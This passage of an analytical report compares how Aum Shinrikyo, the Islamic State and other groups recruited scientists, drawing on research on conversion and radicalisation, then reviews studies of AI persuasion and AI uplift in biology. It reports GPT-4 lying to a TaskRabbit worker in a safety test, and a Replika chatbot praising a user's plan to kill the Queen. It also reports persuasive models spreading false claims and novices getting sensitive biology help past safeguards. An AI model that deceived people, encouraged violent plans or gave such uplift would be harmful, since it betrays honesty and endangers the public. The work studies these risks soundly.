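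Lucey (2021), in *Assessing Chemical Weapon Factors*, compared Aum and the Islamic State and concluded that a safe haven, or an ability to change technical approach, makes a chemical weapons effort more likely. Aum had a haven of sorts too, because Japanese law protected it from interference for years. The comparison can't show how much a haven matters by itself, because it covers only two groups and both produced weapons. Al-Qaeda is a useful third case because it had a haven, in Afghanistan under the Taliban, but still had to look abroad for a microbiologist. In Mosul, by contrast, the Islamic State had trained people and working laboratories as well as protection from the police.

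Because the Islamic State held territory, it could employ specialists it had not converted. Aum had been unable to do this when Joyu looked for a chemical engineer in Russia, where an engineer could have gone to the police. In Mosul the Islamic State ran the police, and much of the work looked like a government job.

The arrangement lasted only while the territory was secure. A university campus was easy for an air force to find, whereas Aum had been able to hide its laboratories from the Japanese police. In early 2016 the American-led coalition bombed laboratories and sent special forces after the specialists. Shortly before his capture, al-Afari visited a car repair shop where badly trained and poorly equipped staff were making chemical weapons. Iraqi forces retook the university in January 2017.

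By 2023 UNITAD had identified 21 people of interest in connection with the program, including foreigners. It believed some were dead; others were in detention or living in third countries.

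## What research says about converting educated people

Sociologists have learned most of what they know about conversion from religious groups that never hurt anyone, because such groups are common and some of them let researchers in. Conversion means taking on a group's beliefs and making its demands one's own. Al-Afari, who said he worked for the Islamic State to keep his job, may never have converted, while Tsuchiya and Hirose certainly did. Research on peaceful groups can't show how a chemist comes to make nerve gas, but it is better evidence than prison interviews of how people join a demanding group, because some of the researchers watched people being recruited and could count those who said no.

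### A model built on 21 converts

*Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) describes a small group of young Americans on the West Coast who, in the early 1960s, were preparing for God to restore the Garden of Eden by 1967. The paper uses a false name for the group, which was an early branch of the Unification Church. Newspapers later called the church's followers Moonies, after its Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon. The two sociologists observed the group closely for about a year and a half and interviewed converts, relatives and workmates. By mid-1963 they had counted 21 converts.

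Lofland and Stark proposed that a person had to meet seven conditions to convert, and compared these to a funnel because each one reduces the number of people who might still convert. Three concern the person before any contact with the group: lasting and painful tension, a habit of explaining problems in religious terms, and a search for a better religion. The other four are a turning point in life, a friendship with a member, weak ties to outsiders, and intensive contact with the group. All 15 converts on whom Lofland and Stark had full information fitted the model, but this is weak evidence for it because they had built it from the same people.

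The convert Lofland and Stark call Lester was a graduate student in linguistics who had won a prestigious fellowship. He became strongly attached to the group's missionary, a middle-aged former professor, and turned his life over to her. Weeks later he admitted that he still had not reconciled her doctrine with his intellect, but she kept answering his questions and he was "beginning to close the holes". His education gave him more objections to raise, but he raised them with someone he already wanted to believe. Other converts also became attached to members while they still doubted the doctrine, and Lofland and Stark concluded that conversion was largely a matter of "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

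Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, tested the seven conditions on American followers of Nichiren Shoshu, a Japanese Buddhist movement whose members chant to a sacred scroll. Snow spent a year and a half in the movement as a nominal convert and went to meetings about three nights a week. He and Phillips also interviewed fifteen core members and took a random sample of 504 testimonies from the movement's newspaper, 330 of which had enough detail to test most of the model.

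| Lofland and Stark's condition | What Snow and Phillips found |
|---|---|
| Lasting, painful tension | Members recalled about three problems each, but some had noticed them only after joining |
| Religious way of explaining problems | 22 percent |
| Search for a religion | 22 percent at most |
| Turning point in life | 72 percent mentioned a possible one, such as a divorce or a lost job |
| Friendship with a member | Friends or relatives had recruited 82 percent |
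| Weak ties to outsiders | Often the opposite, as ties to family and colleagues grew stronger |
| Intensive contact with members | Essential, in Snow's observation |

Snow and Phillips kept only the friendship and the intensive contact. They rejected tension as a necessary condition partly because of how converts talked about their past. One man said he now saw that he had been "a total loser", although at the time he had thought he was "pretty cool". The movement had taught him to see his old life as a problem. Snow and Phillips also had no comparison group, and surveys showed that ordinary Americans reported much the same troubles as the converts. Another sociologist, Max Heirich, compared Catholic Pentecostals with similar people who had not joined, and found that the converts had not been under noticeably more stress.

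The same doubt applies to everything Aum's members later said about their motives. Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, suggest trusting converts' memories of events more than their memories of feelings. By that rule, Tsuchiya's visit to an Aum hall with a friend is solid evidence, but the dissatisfaction he recalled from his schooldays is less reliable. Hirose's memory of wondering what his life was for is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Aum had spent years telling him that this was the question that mattered.

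Greil and Rudy compared ten studies of conversion, each of a different group. Friendship with members mattered in eight of them. They write that intensive involvement mattered in all ten, although their table records no evidence on this for the Mormons. They also found that the original model worked best for groups that outsiders regarded as strange and that expected members to give up their old lives. People who joined such groups had usually been searching for something, and usually had few outside ties or cut them. People who joined more respectable groups had often met them through friends, without searching. Aum was a group of the first kind, and most of its scientists had been searching before they found it.

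Greil and Rudy also warn that many supposed studies of conversion only count people who joined. Some active members of a UFO group doubted its teachings the whole time. Lofland and Stark had found the opposite in the group they studied, where four people sincerely professed the doctrine but did nothing for the group.

### Friends and strangers

Stark later studied recruitment with another sociologist, William Bainbridge. In *Networks of Faith* (1980), they used records from Mormon missionaries in Washington State to compare ways of meeting potential converts. About one contact in a thousand ended in conversion when missionaries knocked on strangers' doors, compared with about half when the meeting took place in the home of a Mormon friend or relative.

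Friendship can't account for all of this enormous gap. Someone who agrees to meet missionaries at a friend's house is probably interested already, and the friend has probably invited the person most likely to say yes. Even so, the church itself relied on friendship. *Networks and Religion* (2014), Everton's review of research on social ties, reports that people were much more likely to become Mormons if they first made friends with some. It also describes instructions for church members to befriend outsiders first, without discussing religion. The church had grown through personal ties from the start. According to *The Basis of Mormon Success*, the first six members recruited mostly relatives and close friends, and the church had 62 members within months, before any missionaries set out.

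The evidence for violent groups is thinner. Everton cites a 2004 study of the global jihadist movement by the psychiatrist Marc Sageman, later one of Danzig's co-authors on Aum. Sageman found that 83 percent of those who joined did so through a social tie. This is close to Snow and Phillips's 82 percent, but neither figure measures the chance that someone with a friend in a movement will join. Sageman's sample would look the same even if nearly everyone who knew a jihadist had stayed out.

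Aum's scientists fit this pattern poorly, since only Tsuchiya is known to have come through a friend. Everton mentions another exception, research on illegal churches in China that recruited many strangers, though Stark later disputed it. The Hare Krishnas were also an exception, because they required members to cut their outside ties and so had no outside friends through whom to recruit. Murai and Hirose discovered Aum through reading, but intensive contact followed when they met Asahara and his followers and eventually moved in with them.

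### Who stayed after the workshops

By the mid-1970s many British and American parents believed that the Unification Church had brainwashed their children. Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, got permission to study the church after a young member with a good history degree from Cambridge asked whether she would be interested. In *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, Barker (2011) recalls spending about two years negotiating terms that included outside funding and a full membership list from which she could choose people at random. She lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time, and her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more.

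She mainly wanted to know how well-educated, middle-class young people came to join, so she followed more than a thousand people who attended residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Recruiters never left guests alone and complimented them profusely. A 1984 review of her book in The Spectator described the later stages of recruitment.

| Stage | Share of those who attended |
|---|---|
| Attended a two-day workshop | 100 percent |
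| Joined for more than a week | 10 percent |
| Full-time members two years later | 4 percent |

Other summaries use slightly different cut-offs. One, quoted in Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie*, reports that fewer than 25 percent joined for more than a week and 5 percent were full-time members after a year. According to the same summary, fewer than one in 200 of those who visited a centre even once were in the movement two years later. These figures are compatible with the table. Barker herself reports that 90 percent did not join and that most of those who did left by their own choice within two years. She also found that a large majority of the first generation of children born into the church later left it.

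If the workshop could override a person's will, most attendees should have joined. They had also volunteered to come, so they should have been easier to win over than the general public. Barker concluded that the church's techniques were "neither irresistible nor irreversible". She mentions an American psychologist, Marc Galanter, who followed 104 workshop guests in the United States at around the same time and got very similar results.

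If brainwashing works on only one person in ten, as a defender of the theory could argue, the method alone can't explain who converts, because the other nine went through it too. Something about the guests or their circumstances must have made a difference. Greil and Rudy report that the people who joined in Galanter's study had a stronger need for company and fewer ties elsewhere than those who did not. Barker also surveyed people who had not joined, and found differences in both thinking and feeling between converts and the rest. BRIN, a British archive of statistics on religion, lists 224 British members, 217 workshop guests and 1,621 people who had applied to attend for her study.

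The workshops still had an effect, since some of the 10 percent would presumably never have joined without that weekend. Barker thought that neither total control nor wholly free choice was likely to explain why people joined. The rate is also specific to one church in one city, and the American branch had a camp in northern California with a reputation for recruiting more systematically and successfully. Even 4 percent is a good result for a recruiter who can keep filling workshops and needs only a few devoted people.

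### The dispute over brainwashing

The academic idea of brainwashing comes from research on prisoners. For *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), Robert Jay Lifton, who later wrote about Aum, interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through the Chinese Communists' political re-education programme. Many of the Westerners had been in prison. Interrogators controlled what these prisoners heard, made them confess repeatedly, and turned their cellmates against them. Lifton ended the book with a list of eight features of such environments, including control of communication, a demand for purity and a cult of confession. Critics of new religions soon applied the list to communes and retreats.

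Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist in Berkeley, became the best-known expert witness for this view in American courts. She ran discussion groups for people who had left new religions, and in *Coming Out of the Cults* (1979) she described how they had trouble making decisions and lapsed into trance-like states. The distress she saw was real, but by her own account about three-quarters of the people in these groups had not left entirely of their own accord, because courts had placed them under their families' legal control.

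Barker's main criticism of proponents of the brainwashing theory in *Religious Movements* (1986), a review of the field, is that they had rarely studied people who still belonged to a group. They relied on former members, especially those whom "deprogrammers" had seized and held until they gave up their faith. Several studies had found that people who left on their own condemned their old groups much less than deprogrammed people did. A deprogrammed person has just heard for days that the group had controlled his mind, and this explanation also relieves him and his parents of blame.

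James Richardson, a sociologist at the University of Nevada, criticized the theory on different grounds. He and several colleagues had studied a commune of young Christians in which many members kept up good relations with their parents, some of whom approved of the group. They also argued that people often try and leave several religious groups in succession. If that is typical, converts play a large part in their own conversion.

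The Unification Church paid for academic conferences, and Barker was among the scholars who defended going to them. Opponents called her an apologist for cults. Her defence of the conferences is a good reason to distrust her impressions of how happy the members seemed, but it matters less for the attrition figures, because an American psychologist independently found similar ones. In 1987 the American Psychological Association declined to endorse a report on deceptive persuasion by a committee that Singer chaired, saying it lacked scientific rigour.

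The opposing sides disagreed less about the evidence than they did in court. Lifton himself found few Westerners who stayed converted after leaving China. Lofland and Stark quote Edgar Schein, who also studied prisoners in China and found that the strongest influence on a prisoner was a cellmate who had already reformed and with whom he had come to identify. Much of the persuasion in prison therefore came through a personal bond.

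Japan went through the same argument in a few months of 1995. Watanabe (1997), in *Reactions to the Aum Affair*, describes how American campaigners flew in after the subway attack and spread the term "mind control" on television. By June, a senior Tokyo prosecutor was telling the press that Aum members were under mind control, which made them hard to prosecute. Shingo Takahashi, a psychiatrist, called mind control a sophisticated form of brainwashing and compared belonging to a destructive cult to drug addiction. Aum, in turn, accused the media and the state of practising mind control.

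The most influential Japanese specialist was Kimiaki Nishida, a social psychologist who had studied the subject at Stanford under Philip Zimbardo, known for his simulated prison experiment. Nishida's book *What Is Mind Control?* came out four months after the attack. He defined mind control as influencing a person's thoughts, feelings and behaviour to serve an organisation's goals, without the person noticing. In his definition, the influence could be temporary or permanent. Lawyers for one former member asked for his and Takahashi's opinions on their client's mental state, hoping for a lighter sentence.

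Nishida's definition of mind control is useful because it does not require force, and Aum's recruits joined without any. But it covers what the influencer hides and why, not how strong the influence is, so a good deal of advertising would qualify. Because a person can be under mind control by this definition and still be able to refuse, it gave the lawyers less than they needed, and the courts rejected their mind-control arguments.

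Some campaigners went further than Nishida. Baffelli and Reader report an interview in which a leading activist justified removing members from cults against their will by saying that nobody who had joined one could be in control of his own mind. On this reasoning, joining a cult proves mind control, so no evidence could count against the claim. Baffelli and Reader also point out that Aum attracted few followers despite all its publicity, which suggests that young Japanese were rather wary of such groups.

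### Why members stay

Benjamin Zablocki, a sociologist at Rutgers University, thought his colleagues had dismissed brainwashing too quickly. In articles from 1997 and 1998, he argued that both sides of the debate had wrongly focused on recruitment. Groups recruit by ordinary means, he wrote, and use brainwashing, if at all, to keep members. It gradually makes the thought of leaving unbearable, even for members who are free to go.

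Barker's figures are much weaker evidence against this view, since the 90 percent who went home after a weekend had never been under such pressure. But they still count against it, because most of the people who did join the church left within two years, so if the church was trying to make leaving unbearable, it usually failed.

Leaving a group can be hard for social as well as psychological reasons. Everton reports a study by Stark and Bainbridge of who gave up early in a small group that was sure the world was about to end. Among the leaders' close relatives, 14 percent left, compared with 25 percent of those related to the leaders only indirectly, for example by marriage, and two-thirds of those with no relatives in the group. The leaders' relatives may have believed more firmly from the start. But they would also have lost their families by leaving, which is a simpler explanation than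 any special technique.

Aum used nearly every method these researchers describe for keeping members, from cutting renunciates off from their relatives to making them afraid of hell. Nakagawa had already killed by the time he spent a month in a cell with Asahara's sermons, an experience much more like the prisons Lifton studied than a weekend workshop. None of this explains why he went to Aum in 1988, when he could have left at any time. Lifton's theory therefore explains the Aum of 1994 better than it explains the yoga classes its scientists first attended.

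Even at that stage members could still leave, and at least four-fifths did after the arrests. Forcing members out may work less well. Barker writes that children whose parents had them kidnapped and deprogrammed often went back to their movement more fanatical than before, and no longer trusted their parents. Statistically, most of them would have left anyway.

### Engineers among Islamist extremists

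Barker's converts were well educated, but a weapons program needs people with technical training. The best-known research on technical education and extremism is by the political sociologists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog. Their paper *Why Are There So Many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?* (2009) covers 404 men from violent Islamist groups, mostly in the Middle East and other Muslim countries. They could establish what 178 of the men had studied after school, and 78 of these, or 44 percent, had studied engineering. In the men's home countries, engineers made up about 18 percent of people with comparable education.

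Biographies of militants are patchy, and journalists may be more likely to report a surprising degree than an ordinary one. Gambetta and Hertog allowed for this by assuming that none of the men with missing information was an engineer. Engineers would still make up 19 percent of the 404, compared with about 3.5 percent of the working-age population in their countries. They extended the work in a book, *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), and found the same pattern.

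One explanation they considered is that recruiters prefer engineers for their ability to build bombs. But left-wing armed groups in Europe and Latin America also needed bombs, and they had hardly any engineers. Many of the Islamist engineers did work unrelated to their degrees, and the groups seem to have cared more about whether a recruit was trustworthy. Asahara chose his weapons workers in much the same way.

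Blocked careers fit the evidence better. From the 1970s, universities in Egypt and elsewhere produced ambitious engineers for economies that had no suitable jobs for them. Saudi Arabia was the exception. Engineers there could easily find good work, and they were not over-represented among its militants. This comparison is a good test because the countries differ in the supposed cause. But blocked careers can't be the whole explanation, because engineers were also over-represented among Islamist extremists who grew up in Western countries, where their prospects were better.

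Gambetta and Hertog therefore added a third factor, a mindset marked by a preference for order and clear answers and a dislike of ambiguity. A large survey of American academics had found that engineers were more conservative and more religious than their colleagues. Such a mindset would also explain why engineers are rare on the violent left but appear on the far right. The evidence is indirect, because nobody had tested the militants' personalities before they joined. Gambetta and Hertog conclude that blocked careers and this mindset worked together.

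Little of this applies to Aum, whose scientists were mostly not engineers and did not have blocked careers. A liking for complete and orderly answers does seem to fit Hirose and Tsuchiya, but it would also fit many scientists who never got involved with a religious group.

### Risk factors and the search for significance

Radicalization is the process by which a person comes to accept or use violence for a cause. The meta-analysis *Cognitive and Behavioral Radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz, Weisburd and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of 127 studies, mostly from wealthy countries, to estimate how strongly different traits are linked with radicalization. Background characteristics such as education and income had some of the weakest links. Traits already known to be linked with ordinary crime, such as low self-control and thrill-seeking, tended to have stronger ones.

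This does not contradict Gambetta and Hertog. They compared what educated men had studied, whereas most of the 127 studies measured how much schooling people had. Most of the studies also measured attitudes, such as whether a person thought violence could be justified, and very few people with such attitudes ever act on them. The list of traits also fits Aum poorly, because men who gave up good salaries for years of fasting and meditation did not lack self-control.

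The psychologist Arie Kruglanski, with Gelfand, Bélanger and other colleagues, argues more generally in *The Psychology of Radicalization and Deradicalization* (2014) that people turn to extremism because they want to matter. This desire becomes urgent when someone suffers a humiliation or failure, fears one, or sees a chance to become a hero. It leads to violence only if the person also finds both a story in which violence earns respect and a group that believes it.

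Jasko, LaFree and Kruglanski (2017), in *Quest for Significance and Violent Extremism*, tested part of this theory on 1,496 people who had committed political crimes in the United States. Those who had failed at work or in their relationships were more likely to have used violence, as were those with radical friends. This supports the theory on one point, but everyone in the sample was already an extremist, so the study can't show who becomes one.

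Hirose is a fair test of the theory because he gave an unusually full account of joining Aum. He was succeeding as a physicist, but doubted the value of his research and wanted a purpose in life. Aum offered him a part in saving the world, which Kruglanski would call an opportunity to gain significance. The group and its story then influenced him, both strongly. In 1995 he was one of the men who released sarin on the subway.

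Kruglanski's theory fits Hirose, but it would fit almost any ambitious person. If he had failed his exams, the failure would have counted as a loss of significance, and since he passed, the chance to save the world counts as a gain. The theory's claim that people are drawn in by a narrative justifying violence is the part that can be tested. Aum's public teaching still forbade killing when Hirose joined, so such a narrative can't have attracted him. He encountered it later, among people he already trusted. The theory is therefore more useful for explaining the years after 1989, when Aum's leaders gave members reasons to kill, than for explaining why Hirose first wrote to Asahara.

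### The chance that a given scientist will convert

Nearly all the research on violent groups examines the backgrounds of people who have already joined. It can show what share of militants were engineers, but an employer or a security service would want to know what share of engineers become militants, which depends on the base rate of joining.

In Gambetta and Hertog's figures, engineers were 44 percent of the educated militants and 18 percent of educated people, so they joined at about 2.4 times the average rate for their level of education. These figures don't show how likely an engineer was to join. If one educated person in 100,000 joins, about one engineer in 41,000 does, and if one in a million joins, about one engineer in 410,000 does. The 44 percent would be the same in both cases, and more detail about the 78 engineers could not show which rate was right.

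The conversion rate depends just as much on who counts as a possible convert. Of the people who attended a Unification Church workshop in London, 4 percent were full-time members two years later, compared with less than half a percent of those who had ever visited a centre. Barker's survey covered 224 British members in a country of about 56 million, or one person in 250,000. All three figures are for the same church at about the same time. A scientist who has just agreed to spend a weekend with a group is in a very different position from one who has never heard of it.

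A better study would start with scientists who had not joined anything and follow them for years. Galanter and Barker could do something like this because a tenth of their subjects joined within days. It is hardly possible for a violent group, because if the true chance of joining were one in 100,000, a researcher who followed a million scientists would find only about ten converts. Researchers also could not randomly assign volunteers to Aum, as they can in experiments on persuasion by AI systems.

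The same arithmetic makes it impractical to pick out future converts in advance. Suppose a questionnaire correctly identified nine out of ten future converts and wrongly flagged only one in twenty other people, which would be far better than any known test. Among 100,000 scientists with one future convert, it would flag about 5,000 innocent people and still have a one in ten chance of missing the convert. Most of the 5,000 would probably resemble Hirose in 1987, with good results, a promising job and some doubt about what it was all for.

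## What has been measured of AI persuasion, recruitment and technical help

Experiments on persuasion by AI chatbots can be far larger than studies of religious converts. The largest have together involved about 100,000 people, and most follow the same steps. Participants rate a political statement from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement), exchange messages for several minutes with an AI model instructed to argue for it, and then rate it again. The researchers compare these ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 points means that the persuasion group's final ratings averaged 10 points higher than the control group's.

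### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The biggest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). The researchers had 19 AI models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically shifted people's views by about 9 points. A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

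The researchers also tested what would make the models more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A later version of the same model, GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply | 2.3 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, became more persuasive when a second model picked their replies. The chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn, and the second model, trained on earlier conversations, chose the one it predicted was most likely to change the person's mind. With this help, a model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o, which was one of OpenAI's leading models at the time. A group with little money could therefore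 run its own persuasive chatbot outside any AI company's control.

Tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference, although many people had feared it would. But the models had only a participant's opinion, the reasons for it and, in some versions, nine details such as age and political party. The result is therefore weak evidence about a chatbot that someone has confided in for months.

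The most persuasive models gave people a large number of factual claims. Telling a model to be as persuasive as possible worked better than telling it to appeal to moral values or to use deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens at length before arguing.

Models that made more claims also made more false ones. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with all the most persuasive settings would move people by about 16 points, and that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

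The false claims were probably a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

Human persuaders also improve with practice, so a fair comparison with AI needs skilled ones. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each in their careers. They also ran a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited the top tenth to compete against the AI. The best performers in each group could win up to £1,000.

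| Persuader | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of the tournament entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Their coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them, and they could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI was still more persuasive. Among people who had opposed a policy at the start, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the different groups of human persuaders.

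The AI won largely because it could write more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The AI's advantage would presumably shrink in spoken conversation, where nobody can take in hundreds of words at once.

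Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants who had received more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of lying.

### Conspiracy theories

Much of the recent interest in AI persuasion began with a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it, then had an AI model respond to that evidence in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average and was no higher two months later. Many psychologists had thought such beliefs met emotional needs and evidence would hardly affect them.

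*Just the Facts* (2026) examines why these conversations work. Belief fell more when the AI argued from facts, whereas rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy did not explain the larger changes. Some of the evidence is participants' own explanations, which may be unreliable. But the findings agree with the political experiments, and they contrast with religious conversion, in which friendship is important.

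Facts, or what look like facts, can also lead people into a conspiracy theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for and against conspiracy theories in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, and found that people were not inherently more resistant to the arguments for them. A later correction could undo the effect. Instructing the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting the theories, and one leading model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to try. These safeguards would do little to stop someone who runs an open-source model and wants it to mislead people.

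Participants also wrote mock social media posts. The posts changed a lot among people the AI had talked out of a conspiracy theory, but little among people it had talked into one. If this holds outside the experiment, people can come to believe a falsehood more strongly without doing much to spread it.

### How long the effects last

A recruiter needs a change of mind to last, and most of these experiments measured it within minutes. The table shows the main follow-ups.

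| What the AI argued about | Effect at first | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Political issues, 2025 study | About 9 points | 36 to 42 percent of it left after one month |
| Candidates for US president | 2 to 3 points | About a third of it left after one month |
| Political issues, 2026 study | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Conspiracy theories, 2024 study | Belief down about 20 percent | No weaker after two months |

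The follow-up figures in the first row are for GPT-4o. In the study of candidates, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot for about six minutes before the 2024 election (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) points out that even 2 to 3 points is more than the average political advertisement achieves. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect on unsuspecting people could be different.

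In the 2026 study, the AI's effect had shrunk by about 85 percent at the follow-up, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. It is unclear why the change in conspiracy beliefs lasted better. People may keep hearing both sides of a political issue, while few keep hearing detailed arguments about an old conspiracy theory. All these follow-ups came after short conversations in experiments, so they do not show what happens when a person talks to the same chatbot every day for a year, which would be closer to the intensive contact that religious groups rely on.

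### From opinions to actions

Agreeing with a statement commits a person to nothing, so researchers have begun to measure what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, a participant had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. A seven-minute conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

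The chatbots that changed opinions the most were no better than the others at getting signatures. Of eight strategies, arguing from facts about the issue was the worst at getting people to sign, though it was among the best at changing opinions. Helping people plan exactly how they would act, or leading them from small commitments to larger ones, worked somewhat better, and a mixture of all the strategies worked best. Results from opinion surveys may therefore be a poor predictor of what a chatbot can get people to do.

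Opinions shifted mostly among people who had not supported the cause, but the extra signatures came mostly from existing supporters, whom the chatbots had prompted to sign.

In the final experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for years increased it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

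These studies measured much smaller acts than a serious crime by a specialist. Signing a petition is legal and takes a minute, and the donors gave up less than a pound. The studies also measured average changes in thousands of people, but a group that wants a chemist needs one person to change completely and stay changed, perhaps for years. An average can't show whether such a person exists, and no ethics committee would let researchers try to talk a chemist into making a poison. The petition results don't allow a reliable guess either, because they depended heavily on people who already agreed with the cause, and very few people in a general survey would already sympathise with mass murder.

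### Delusions and violent plans

The evidence about chatbots and violence comes from individual cases, of which probably the best documented is Jaswant Singh Chail's. On Christmas Day 2021 Chail, aged 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he had come to kill the Queen. In the weeks before, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages, many of them romantic or sexual, with a chatbot companion he had created on the app Replika. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed.

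Chail pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act, among other charges, and in October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, to begin in a psychiatric hospital. The court accepted that he had become psychotic, but the judge found that he had thought about killing before he became psychotic. Chail had also already tried to join the armed forces to get close to the royal family. The messages show that the chatbot encouraged a plan he brought to it, but not whether he would have given up the plan if the chatbot had objected.

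Other cases rest on allegations. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology executive in Connecticut, killed his mother and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusion that she was part of a conspiracy against him. Soelberg had posted recordings of some conversations online, and they are good evidence that the chatbot agreed with delusional ideas. It is much harder to prove that its agreement led to the killing, because he had a history of mental illness.

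In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so this would be more than half a million people. The figure does not show how many of them became ill because of a chatbot, since many people have these illnesses anyway, and a person who is already ill may turn to a chatbot for company. Even if only a tiny share of these users were considering violence, a considerable number of people could be in Chail's position.

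Some people have also formed groups around what their chatbots told them. Adele Lopez's essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), published on the forum LessWrong, collects posts by users who believed they had awakened a conscious being in a chatbot. Many of these chatbots used similar mystical language about spirals and recursion. Users published manifestos on the chatbots' behalf and met others online who shared their beliefs. This evidence is anecdotal, and public posts can't show how many users were sincere, how long they stayed interested, or how much they would have given up for the group.

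### People who did not know whom they were helping

A chatbot can hire someone for a small task without changing that person's beliefs. OpenAI described an early example in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. During a safety test, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

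The worker unknowingly took part in a harmless test. The testers had set the task and helped the model carry it out, so the model was not recruiting someone for its own ends. The test does show that a short, plausible lie can be enough to get someone to do a small job that looks ordinary.

People ran the better-known operations that used unwitting helpers. In August 2026 OpenAI exposed a group in Russia that had used ChatGPT to write social media posts, mostly in English. The operation seems to have centred on the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a community of experts in Israel. Its website listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), none of whom had heard of the institute, according to CFR's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. The operation used only these experts' names, without their consent.

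A second Russian operation had real staff. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) that OpenAI had banned the accounts behind it in October. By OpenAI's account, the operators ran a front research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents, and some of their claims spread widely enough for officials to deny them.

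Russian operators ran this centre, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that ChatGPT chose or managed the employees. Setting up a front organisation and hiring people under false pretences are old methods that need no AI. ChatGPT probably made the forgeries faster and cheaper to produce. OpenAI can see what its users typed but has less direct knowledge of what the employees in Latin America believed.

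### Help in the laboratory

AI could also give a group technical skills that none of its members have. Researchers call the improvement AI help makes to a person's performance "uplift", and most public research on it concerns biology. There was good reason to expect a large effect. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models.

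AI helps novices solve difficult biology problems on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices such problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also outscored experts working without AI on three of the four tests that had expert results.

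The study was small, with ten people on the written problems and 47 on those that required programming. But the difference was large, even though the participants did not use the AI well, since the models often scored higher alone than when a novice used them. About 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

Laboratory work is a harder test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete a series of tasks that together represent the work of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models with some of the usual safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.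 Participants received training only in laboratory safety and how to use the AI models.

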